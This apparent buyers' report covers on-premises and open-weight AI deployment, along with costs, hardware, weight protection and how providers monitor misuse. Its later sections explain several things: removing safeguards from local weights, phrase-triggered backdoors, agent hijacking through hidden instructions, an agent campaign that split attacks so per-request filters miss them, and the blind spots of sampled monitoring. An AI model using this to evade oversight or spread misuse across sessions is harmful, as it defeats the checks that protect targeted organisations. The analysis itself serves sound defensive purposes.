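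Anthropic is clearer about its self-hosted sandboxes, where an agent runs its tools on the customer's machines. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a program on the customer's machine collects a task from a queue at Anthropic. Claude, running on Anthropic's side, requests a command, and the customer's machine carries it out and sends back the result.

Anthropic stores the transcript until the customer deletes it. These sandboxes are not eligible for zero data retention or for use with patient records under HIPAA. A hospital that chose them for privacy could therefore get weaker terms than it would for ordinary requests to the same model.

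Blocking incoming connections does not stop prompts from reaching the vendor, because the customer's machine makes all the connections itself. Anthropic's *self hosted environments*, a guide to running Claude Code this way, states that Anthropic never connects into the customer's network. The customer's machine can still send Anthropic every prompt, and does so by default.

In November Anthropic began a private beta in which customers run the whole agent service themselves. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer takes over the software that directs the agent, the sandboxes, the passwords and the session history. This keeps passwords and long transcripts off Anthropic's machines. The model still runs outside the customer's machines, as *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) points out. Customers choose whether to send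 model requests to Anthropic, a cloud company or their own gateway, and an existing zero-retention agreement covers the requests that go to Anthropic.

### Products that bring the weights on site

Google installs Gemini on the customer's own machines through the isolated version of Google Distributed Cloud, where prompts have no route to Google. The US government had authorised that version for classified work before Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Customers without internet access carry the platform's software in on a portable drive and then compare its hash with the expected value, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains.

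Google also offers a connected version, which needs an internet connection of at least 1 gigabit per second for downloads. In *Installation requirements*, Google Cloud tells customers to open their firewall for remote management, model downloads, attestation and a "recitation check service". The name of this last service suggests that it checks for answers that repeat existing text. It might send Google part of an answer or only a fingerprint of it, and Google does not specify which. The Hamburg firm would need a written explanation before entering a witness statement.

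Amazon announced in December 2026 that customers could run Claude in their own data centres for the first time. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides space and power for an "AI Factory", and AWS installs and operates the machines. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way. This gives OpenAI's customers a clearer on-site option than the Dell partnership.

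The prompts stay in the customer's building, but AWS still controls the machines, so this arrangement is closer to a private cloud than to local deployment. AWS says its Nitro v7 hardware prevents even its own operators from reading the data. Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026) found no independent test of that claim and no description of the system running without a connection to AWS. It is also unsettled how far the CLOUD Act reaches into such an installation. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* advises buyers to ask which logs and measurements leave the building.

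There is little experience with such installations so far. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the Turkish bank Akbank already uses the service, but Amazon says only that Akbank is among the organisations "looking to" do so.

Mistral and Cohere have sold models that need much less hardware. Mistral did not publish the weights of Mistral Medium 3 when it launched the model in May 2025, but said companies could run it themselves on four or more GPUs. Cohere designed Command A, released the same year, to run on two. Anyone could download Command A for research, but commercial use required a licence. Both models can run entirely on the customer's machines, but a buyer still has to check whether the contract requires usage reports or licence checks, and ask whether the software works on an isolated network.

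| Product | What is on the customer's premises | Where the model reads the prompt | Published hardware or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with Dell's data platform | Stored data | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes | The agent's tools and working files | Anthropic's side | Any suitable Linux or macOS machine |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | All the agent software, passwords and history | Wherever the customer sends the requests | None |
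| Gemini, connected | The model | On site, with a question over the recitation check | One specified Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs |
| Gemini, isolated | The model | On site | Price by quotation |
| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | The model, on machines AWS operates | On site | Price by quotation |
| Mistral Medium 3 | The model | On site | Four GPUs |
| Command A | The model | On site | Two GPUs |

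The server for connected Gemini weighs 113 kg and can draw 11 kilowatts. The customer has to buy Google's exact configuration, and a Google technician installs the software. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists connected infrastructure, not including Gemini, from $35 a month per virtual processor, with a minimum of 96, or $3,360 a month. A five-year commitment reduces that to $1,344 a month. These prices are for running a company's ordinary programs on Google-certified hardware it already has.

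### Why developers hesitate

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Mistral had watermarked the model, which can help a developer trace a leak, but it could not recall the copies that other people had downloaded. A leak of a company's newest model would do much more damage, because competitors could study it and anyone with enough hardware could run it without paying.

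Developers also find it harder to charge for installed models. A provider can count tokens when it hosts the model, but not when the model runs on a customer's isolated network. One solution is to charge per machine. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) promised a single Gemini licence per server, with no usage limits or tracking. A firm could then run the server all night at no extra charge.

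Google prices the isolated platform by the services and capacity a customer uses, and the bill is calculated on site. Customers using connected Gemini must enable one of Google's metering services. Dell may have been describing only the model's licence, while Google charges separately for the platform, so a buyer should ask for one quotation that covers both.

Local installation also raises safety concerns. Someone who obtains readable weights can train the model to stop refusing, or run it without the developer's safety classifiers. Even an honest customer's safeguards can become outdated. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks because the model is hosted. On an isolated server, the old classifier would keep running until someone carried in the new one. The customer might also want to delay an update that blocked more harmless requests.

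### How developers protect the weights

The strongest protection is to keep the weights encrypted except inside an enclave. The connected version of Gemini runs in Intel enclaves, and the server's disks have built-in encryption. Cirrascale, a cloud company, sells both connected and isolated versions. According to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the model on Cirrascale's appliance disappears when the machine is unplugged. If that means readable weights exist only in working memory, someone who stole the server would not get them.

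A dishonest customer with a running machine is harder to stop. The server Google specifies uses Intel processors and DDR5 memory, a combination that the TEE.fail attack defeated. An attacker would still have to take further steps to get a model's weights, but Google has reason to care who buys the server.

Amazon told reporters that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to offer Claude on-site (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). AWS still operates the machines, which probably helps too, because the customer's administrators have fewer opportunities to copy anything.

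A licence check offers weaker protection. The software starts the model only if it finds a valid licence, either by contacting the developer or, on an isolated network, by reading a signed file with an expiry date. This can stop a customer from using more servers than it has paid for, but it can't stop someone with readable weights from running them with different software. The Hamburg firm should find out what happens when the licence expires, because a shutdown in the middle of a trial could be damaging.

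Developers can also reserve the right to audit a customer's machines. In a law firm or hospital, an audit could expose to an outsider the material that running the model locally was meant to protect. The contract should let the auditor count servers and inspect licence files but not read prompts, answers or logs. An audit can discourage a company with a reputation to lose from misusing the model, but it would not have stopped the employee who leaked Miqu.

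### What the customer gets compared with open weights

Support is the clearest advantage. With Gemini, Google maintains the software and Dell repairs the server. AWS backs its AI Factories with service level agreements, which are contractual promises about performance. A firm with no machine-learning engineers may value such support more than access to the weights. Most open-weight licences supply the model "as is", though a company can pay someone else to support it.

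A contract also lets the customer hold the vendor liable, but often for less than the customer expects. OpenAI covers API customers against certain claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if, for example, the customer has switched off relevant safety features. Its licence for installed software has the same general liability limits as its other services. A firm that could lose a major client over a leak should compare that loss with the contract's liability cap.

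The closed model may also be more capable, but the developer can offer fewer models for on-site use than it hosts itself. Cornelißen notes that access to Claude's Fable models in an AI Factory depends on the country. The firm should test the exact version it would receive, because a good result from the developer's website may come from a different model.

In exchange, the customer usually cannot inspect or change the model. Encrypted weights prevent the customer's researchers from studying how the model reaches an answer or searching its internals for hidden behaviour, so they can only test what it does. Customers also depend on the developer for any further training. The Emory team could train Gemma on radiology reports because it had the weights. OpenAI's terms for installed software forbid modification.

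The customer may also lose the model when the contract ends. OpenAI can terminate its installed-software licence by written notice, after which the customer must delete every copy. An export order could also stop an American developer from supplying updates or renewing a licence. With open weights, the Hamburg firm could keep the file and repeat an analysis two years later if a court questioned it. With a closed model, it would need a contract that let it keep running the same version, without contacting the developer, until the case and any appeals had ended.

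## Running an open-weight model: choice, hardware, cost and security

If the Hamburg firm downloads an open-weight model, it doesn't have to negotiate over expiry dates, because nobody can disable a file the firm already holds. But its own staff have to choose the model, buy machines that can run it, and keep those machines secure.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was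 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months for general ability in the first part of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern when it tested GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it in overall ability to a closed model six months older, and in cybersecurity to one four months older. The two groups used different tests, so either figure is only a rough guide for a security team.

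Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private tests. One likely reason is that developers train on material that resembles the public questions.

Amazon's (2026) results for Ergo fit this explanation. On DeepSWE, a common programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks and Ergo 74.2%, and both beat Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On software tasks that Amazon took from its own business and kept out of Ergo's training, Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. The choice of tasks may have helped Ergo against Kimi, but Amazon had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's model.

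A single overall score can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular buyer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how well two models found several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. For a law firm with very large case files, that result matters more than programming scores.

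Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of the model's training. The model's score on Moonshot's own exploit-writing test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. GLM-5.3, which Barry ranks first among open-weight models in cybersecurity, may suit security teams better.

### What the licence allows

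Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, the model from which it developed K3.1 Pro, lets anyone use and modify the weights free of charge, with conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. A product or service that uses the model must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

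Moonshot exempts internal use from both conditions, unless a third party receives the model's output. A law firm that sends clients memos drafted with Kimi therefore probably can't rely on the exemption. The Hamburg firm doesn't need it, because it doesn't sell access to models and, with 120 lawyers, is unlikely to earn $20 million a month. A global law firm might earn that much, and it would have to work out whether legal advice is a "service" under the licence and where it could display the name.

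K3.1 Pro has its own licence, and Amazon wrote a separate one for Ergo, so the firm must read the terms for the exact version it downloads. It should keep a dated copy of those terms with the weights. If it plans to fall back on a hosted Kimi model, it should also ask whether the host has an agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

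### Testing on past cases

Amazon's results are a good reason for the Hamburg firm to test models on its own work. It could use a finished dispute in which its lawyers have already found every payment to a certain consultant, and check whether each model finds the same payments.

The number of known payments limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If a model misses a fraction *p* of payments, its chance of finding all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A model that finds all 60 payments in one case could therefore still miss about 5% of payments in general. The firm would need around 300 known payments, with no misses, to be reasonably confident that its miss rate was below 1%. Both estimates assume that the payments in the next case are no harder to find.

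The firm should run the test on the version it will install, since compressing a model to save memory can make it less accurate. The test should include the longest files the firm's lawyers use and have several people send requests at once. A small model that passes will be far cheaper to run than a large one.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the processors' fast memory, with room left for the text it is working on. A rough formula is

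memory = *N* × *b* + *c* × *T* × *U*

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* the bytes used to store each one, *c* the bytes that the KV cache needs per token, *T* the tokens in each user's text, and *U* the number of people using the model at the same moment. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes. At 4 bits it takes half a byte.

| Model | Number of weights | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
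|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, the best model on the dental notes | 14.7 billion | 29 GB | 7.4 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

Qwen2.5-14B dates from 2024, but the arithmetic is the same for a newer model of that size. For each token, Qwen2.5-14B stores, in each of its 48 layers, a key and a value. Each consists of eight groups of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, so *c* is 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.2 MB. A 30,000-token file then needs 5.9 GB of cache. With 4-bit weights, one lawyer could work on such a file using a 16 GB graphics card. Five lawyers with files of that length would need about 37 GB in total, mostly for the cache.

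Kimi's cache grows more slowly than this formula suggests, because some of its layers keep a fixed-size summary. The main difficulty is fitting its weights in memory. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which reduces calculation, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

Real files are also larger than the formula predicts, because they contain scaling factors and developers leave some parts of the model uncompressed. Spheron, which rents out processors, reports that the compressed version of Kimi K3 takes 1.56 TB, where the formula gives 1.4 TB. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the compressed version of Amazon's model takes 626 GB instead of 550 GB. Adding 15% to the formula's answer would have covered both.

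That margin can determine which server a buyer needs. A machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors has 1,536 GB of memory, about 25 GB too little for Kimi K3. One with eight B300s has 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB for users' text. An older server with eight 80 GB processors could hold Ergo, but the 14 GB left over would be too little to serve many people.

Less hardware means a weaker model. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the leading model on a general index, and the best model that fits on one processor 23 points below. A smaller model may still be good enough for sorting letters or extracting diagnoses, as it was in the hospital trials.

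### When owning the hardware is cheaper

*From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which local hardware is much cheaper. A hospital sends 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, each with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices, this would cost $900,000 a year. A server with four Nvidia A100 processors could handle the same load for a one-time cost of $150,000.

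The example omits staff and electricity costs, and GPT-4o is an old model that costs more than many better ones. In December 2026 Amazon charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for hosted Ergo, which would reduce the hospital's bill to about $300,000. The volume of 648,000 requests a day is also hard to believe, because a hospital with 3,000 staff would need 216 requests per employee, though patients would send some of them.

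Dividing the monthly cost of owning the server by the hosted price of a request gives a fairer comparison. If the $150,000 server lasts four years, it costs $3,125 a month. Electricity adds about $440 if the server draws 3 kilowatts day and night at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Half the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds $6,250. The total is about $9,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses the server.

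Each of the hospital's requests would cost $0.00128 on hosted Ergo, so the $9,800-a-month server becomes cheaper above roughly 7.7 million requests a month.

| Requests per month | Hosted Ergo | Owned server |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $64 | $9,800 |
| 1 million | $1,280 | $9,800 |
| 7.7 million | $9,800 | $9,800 |
| 19.4 million (the hospital in the example) | $24,800 | $9,800 |

To break even, the server would have to run at full speed for nearly five hours every day, including weekends. This estimate favors the server, because Zhang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and a hosted model of that size would probably cost less than Ergo.

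Buyers also have to plan for the busiest hour. When Zhang and colleagues ran four hospital services on a single A100 processor, using a model with 8 billion weights, the services with the strictest response-time limits began to exceed them above ten requests a second. Giving each service its own small add-on trained for its task cut the volume the system could process by 45% on average. A hospital that buys enough processors for its busiest hour will leave many of them idle when demand is low.

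The Hamburg firm's requests are longer but far fewer. If each of its 120 lawyers sends 20 a day for 21 working days, the firm makes 50,400 requests a month. If each request includes 10,000 tokens of documents and gets a 1,000-token answer, hosted Ergo would charge about $655 a month, and the $150,000 server would cost 15 times as much per month.

The firm could instead buy a small machine for the files that have to stay in the office. The €8,000 graphics card in the European bar council's guide costs €167 a month over four years. With electricity and one day of an engineer's time, the monthly total might be around €900. At the speeds the guide gives, five criminal lawyers each sending 20 requests a day would keep the machine busy for three or four hours a day. A hosted service would do that work for about $27 a month, so nearly all the €900 pays for confidentiality, which is a modest expense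 for a firm with a client under investigation.

The largest models are harder to justify on cost. Hyperstack, another company that rents out processors, ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour soon after the model's release in July 2026. That was a spot price, which is discounted because the owner can take the machine back at short notice. A month of continuous use at that rate would cost $46,700, excluding staff. Moonshot's hosted service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, or about $1,500 for all the firm's requests. Renting a machine would also mean sending the firm's files to the company that owns it.

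Hosted prices may change during a server's four-year life. By Mozilla's figures, the price of the cheapest model about as good as the original GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in under four years. Further falls would raise the volume of use above which owning a server is cheaper. But in August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, while anyone running its models on their own machines paid nothing extra.

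### Securing the machine

A downloaded model can include program code as well as weights. Files in the safetensors format contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, whereas files in some older formats can run code when loaded. Staff should download from the developer's official page, record the exact version and compare each file's hash with the published one. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but a dishonest developer could still have published a harmful file.

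The safest policy is to refuse any model that requires running code supplied with it, but that would exclude the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi. The examples in Moonshot's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* enable a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets the software run code that comes with the model. The commands in *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the earlier model on the widely used serving program vLLM, also enable it. A team that wants Kimi should have a programmer read this code, copy the approved version to the server and block further downloads. Otherwise a later change by the developer, or by someone who had taken over its account, could reach the server unnoticed.

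The server itself should have no route to the internet, and Bonn's published design is a good one to copy.

An organization also needs to control which colleagues on its internal network can use the model. In the vLLM guide's example, the user's program connects with "EMPTY" in place of a password, and the server accepts connections on every network it is connected to. If an engineer at a law firm copied these settings, anyone in the office could use the model. The firm should put a gateway in front of the server to check each person's login and, as in a hospital, their permissions.

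In one of the guide's arrangements for large models, one machine reads the prompt and another writes the answer, so the KV cache has to travel between them. Luo and colleagues showed that an attacker can turn a captured cache back into text, so this connection needs its own network, separate from ordinary office traffic. In the guide's setup, the server also reuses cached work between requests. A firm that must keep two teams' data separate should turn this off or give each team its own copy of the model.

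The firm needs to keep a record of who used the model, when and for which case, but it can usually delete the prompts and answers much sooner than that record. While it keeps them, it should encrypt them and give the key to someone other than the person who runs the server, so that no single administrator can read every client's secrets.

Updates have become more urgent because attackers can use AI to study them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This worked for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Developers of open-source serving software publish their fixes in the same way, so the firm should install them within days, even if someone has to carry them to an isolated network by hand.

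The weights need no such updates, but changing the surrounding software can affect the answers. The vLLM guide warns that a mismatch between two settings on AMD processors can "corrupt output without an error", so staff should rerun part of their test on past cases after every update.

### Running a model from China

Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Using one does not necessarily send data to China, though buyers often assume it does. Anyone who uses the app or hosted service of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sends prompts to Moonshot. If an American cloud company hosts a Moonshot model, the prompts go to that company instead. A firm that runs the model on its own isolated machines sends prompts to neither. The operator's location therefore affects who can read the data. How far to trust the model's answers is a separate question, which depends partly on who developed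 it.

NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's open-weight models. CAISI later wrote that these models were more vulnerable than leading American models to agent hijacking through hidden instructions. It also wrote that GLM-5.2 appeared more robust to such attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

The evaluators are not neutral about the competition between the United States and China. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's negative findings about Chinese models are more credible because it also publishes positive ones that don't support that argument. It judged GLM-5.2, for example, to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

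The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found that it helped with attacks on computer systems without objecting. An incident response team might want a model with such weak refusals, but a hospital would have to rely more on its own access controls, because the model would do little to stop a dishonest employee.

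A developer could also plant a backdoor by training the model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears. The main findings that CAISI and NIST have published concern weak safeguards, hijacking and censorship, not planted backdoors. This is limited reassurance, because a well-hidden backdoor would pass the same tests. An article in Just Security argues that the presence of backdoors is measurable and that the US should set standards for it. Testers can measure how any model, including an American one, reacts to the triggers they try, but they cannot try every phrase.

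An isolated network keeps a backdoored model or a hijacked agent from sending files out, but users can still carry away a slanted summary or faulty code. This risk varies with the work. An asylum lawyer could test for bias by giving the model the same account of persecution twice, once set in China and once elsewhere, and comparing the summaries. A radiology department that uses the model only to put reports in a standard format has much less reason to worry about political bias, though it still needs to check accuracy.

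A buyer who remains uneasy can choose Ergo or a European model. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is about three months further behind than Kimi, though it did better on Amazon's private tasks. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A later ban could make it unlawful for an American firm to keep using a copy it already had. Even without a ban, some clients may forbid Chinese models.

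### How far confidentiality drives adoption

Confidentiality is clearly one reason people choose open-weight models, but it is hard to separate from cost in the available surveys. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Mozilla says cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing models, but gives no percentage for either.

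The sample consists of people who build software, so it gives little idea of what a hospital board or a court would decide. A developer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company counts as a user of open models, even though the data leaves the building. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology.

In the same survey, 26% of respondents named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, almost as many as the 27% who named the cost of computing. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. For some developers, then, an open-weight model brought new security work along with any privacy it offered.

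Traffic figures suggest that customers choose open-weight models more for cost than for confidentiality. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the share of tokens going to open-weight models on a service run by the cloud company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The service passes requests to many hosted models, so every request left the customer's machines, and a wish to keep data in-house cannot explain the rise. The companies Gillin interviewed talked mainly about paying too much for frontier models on easy tasks.

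Lower prices alone had not been enough to shift most use to open models. Researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue had earlier found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use on OpenRouter, a similar service, although open ones cost less and often performed as well, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Better open-weight models probably helped to reduce the closed models' share.

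Some buyers want independence from vendors. An analyst at SlashData told Mozilla that 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% prioritized ownership. These buyers may have feared losing a service, as Fable 5's customers did in June, but they may also have wanted to modify the model or control the data. There is less evidence on refusals, and most of it comes from Hugging Face's investigation.

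SlashData found that, among professional developers who used open models, 53% at small businesses and 57% at large enterprises ran them in production, meaning in applications people used. For closed models, the share rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. If confidentiality were the main motive for running open-weight models, the difference for open models might be larger, because large companies tend to have stricter rules and more money for hardware. Many large companies seem content to rely on a contract with a provider.

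The results could be different for hospitals, courts and ministries, which the surveys do not report separately. The hospital in Bonn and the Swiss court bought their own processors to protect their data, and confidentiality plainly mattered more to them than price. The surveys do not show how many organisations have done the same.

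## What confidentiality does to safety monitoring

The hospital in Bonn and the Swiss court kept documents away from AI providers by buying their own processors. As a result, no provider can monitor their use of those models for misuse. This is not a concern when a radiologist is correcting a report, but it can also hide an employee planning a break-in, a thief using a stolen login, or an AI agent doing things nobody asked for.

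### What providers' monitoring does

Providers use safety classifiers that can block a dangerous request immediately. They also monitor activity across sessions, have people review some flagged text, and can suspend an account for serious misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes blocking and monitoring as layers of a defence that begins with the model's training.

Classifiers are fast, but one that assesses each request separately cannot use the user's earlier requests as context. A human reviewer can spot an innocent explanation that the classifier missed, such as research for a novel. Suspending users prevents them from repeatedly rewording a blocked request.

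Monitoring also lets a developer use one customer's attempted misuse to improve safeguards for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, when the company's detection systems find harmful answers, its safety staff can work with the training teams to change how they reward the model, or adjust the standing instructions of models already in use. A developer learns nothing from a model on an isolated network unless the customer reports back.

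Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse that a classifier could miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that each conversation looks like ordinary research on its own.

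### How weak signals add up

A small calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and several kinds of question are each ten times as common among attackers as among other users. If one account asks *n* of these questions, the odds that it belongs to an attacker are

(1 / 9,999) × 10<sup>*n*</sup>

The middle column of the table turns these odds into percentages.

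| Suspicious questions from one account | Chance that it belongs to an attacker | The same, if 50 of the 10,000 accounts belong to security testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 2.0% |

A provider that can connect six requests has good reason to act, but a filter that judges each request alone never has more than one request as evidence.

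The middle column assumes that the signals are independent within each group, so that an attacker who asks one of these questions is no more likely than other attackers to ask the next, and the same holds for everyone else. This is often untrue, because professional security testers ask all of them. The last column adds 50 testers who ask the questions as often as attackers do. However many questions an account asks, there are then 50 testers for every attacker, so the chance that the account belongs to an attacker can never exceed 1 in 51. More monitoring of the same kind would not raise that limit. To distinguish attackers from testers, the provider would need to know who the user was, or ask somebody who did.

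A provider may be able to count signals without keeping the prompts, by updating a running score for each account and discarding the text. But the score covers only what the provider was looking for at the time. If the provider learns of a new attack technique on Friday, it cannot search Monday's prompts for it unless someone kept them. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who describes OpenAI and Anthropic as both relying on derived signals but disagreeing about how much raw text they also need.

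### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers for these models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their data. But organisations with zero data retention had to switch retention on for any workspace or cloud account where they wanted to use the new models. They could keep zero retention for older models.

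Anthropic's reason was that these models were much more capable than earlier ones, including at tasks useful to criminals. It wrote that its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example that the company published later, in its September threat report. The operation targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter checking one of those agents might have found only a small, fairly ordinary task.

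Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR lets an outside company process even health data under the right contract. But a company may have promised its clients more than the law requires. Customers told Anthropic that if they added another supplier to handle data, they would have to notify all their clients and update contracts.

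Some objections concerned confidential material other than personal data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that requiring data logs would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic still considered the requirement essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

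### Two schemes for monitoring without human readers

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would detect such patterns while customers kept zero data retention. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed that Anthropic was working on something similar. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes Douglas as saying that the data would sit "in infrastructure you own and control", with Anthropic supplying the automated monitoring.

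Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the design, including security chiefs from the largest US banks, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and Anthropic later added Fable 5.2. This zero-retention exception covers customers' internal applications, and Anthropic can also let some companies that build products on Claude extend the exception to their own business customers. Classifiers still check each request.

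Anthropic therefore went some months without retained data from those customers, though it had described such data in August as essential. It may have judged that the customers it selected posed little risk, or it may have been losing too much business, or both. Either way, the exception is evidence that Anthropic did not think every customer needed the same monitoring.

Both schemes have since reached customers. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation now cites the technical white paper it had promised. Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in late November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. EFS was not yet available on Microsoft Foundry.

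In OpenAI's scheme, a classifier flags suspicious exchanges for further checking, and a sampling rule selects others. The system encrypts these exchanges and keeps them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. The customer must not set the storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each exchange is stored so that its software can compare related ones. If the software finds a pattern, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity.

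EFS analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic. When it detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the report from its storage or feed it into its existing alert system.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage; in another version, encrypted on OpenAI's machines | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
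| Who has the keys | The customer can add its own; OpenAI's key alone then cannot open a record | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed services |
| What the provider's staff learn | The category and severity of an alert | No prompts or answers |
| Who investigates | The customer, which may share evidence with OpenAI to appeal | The customer |

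Because OpenAI uses sampling, its system could easily miss one or both of the conversations in Houze's example. If neither triggers the classifier and the system stores one exchange in ten at random, the chance that it stores both is only 1%. OpenAI can reduce this problem by having the classifier refer weak signals too, but the system then stores more of the customer's text. A security team comparing the schemes should ask what share of its traffic each would store.

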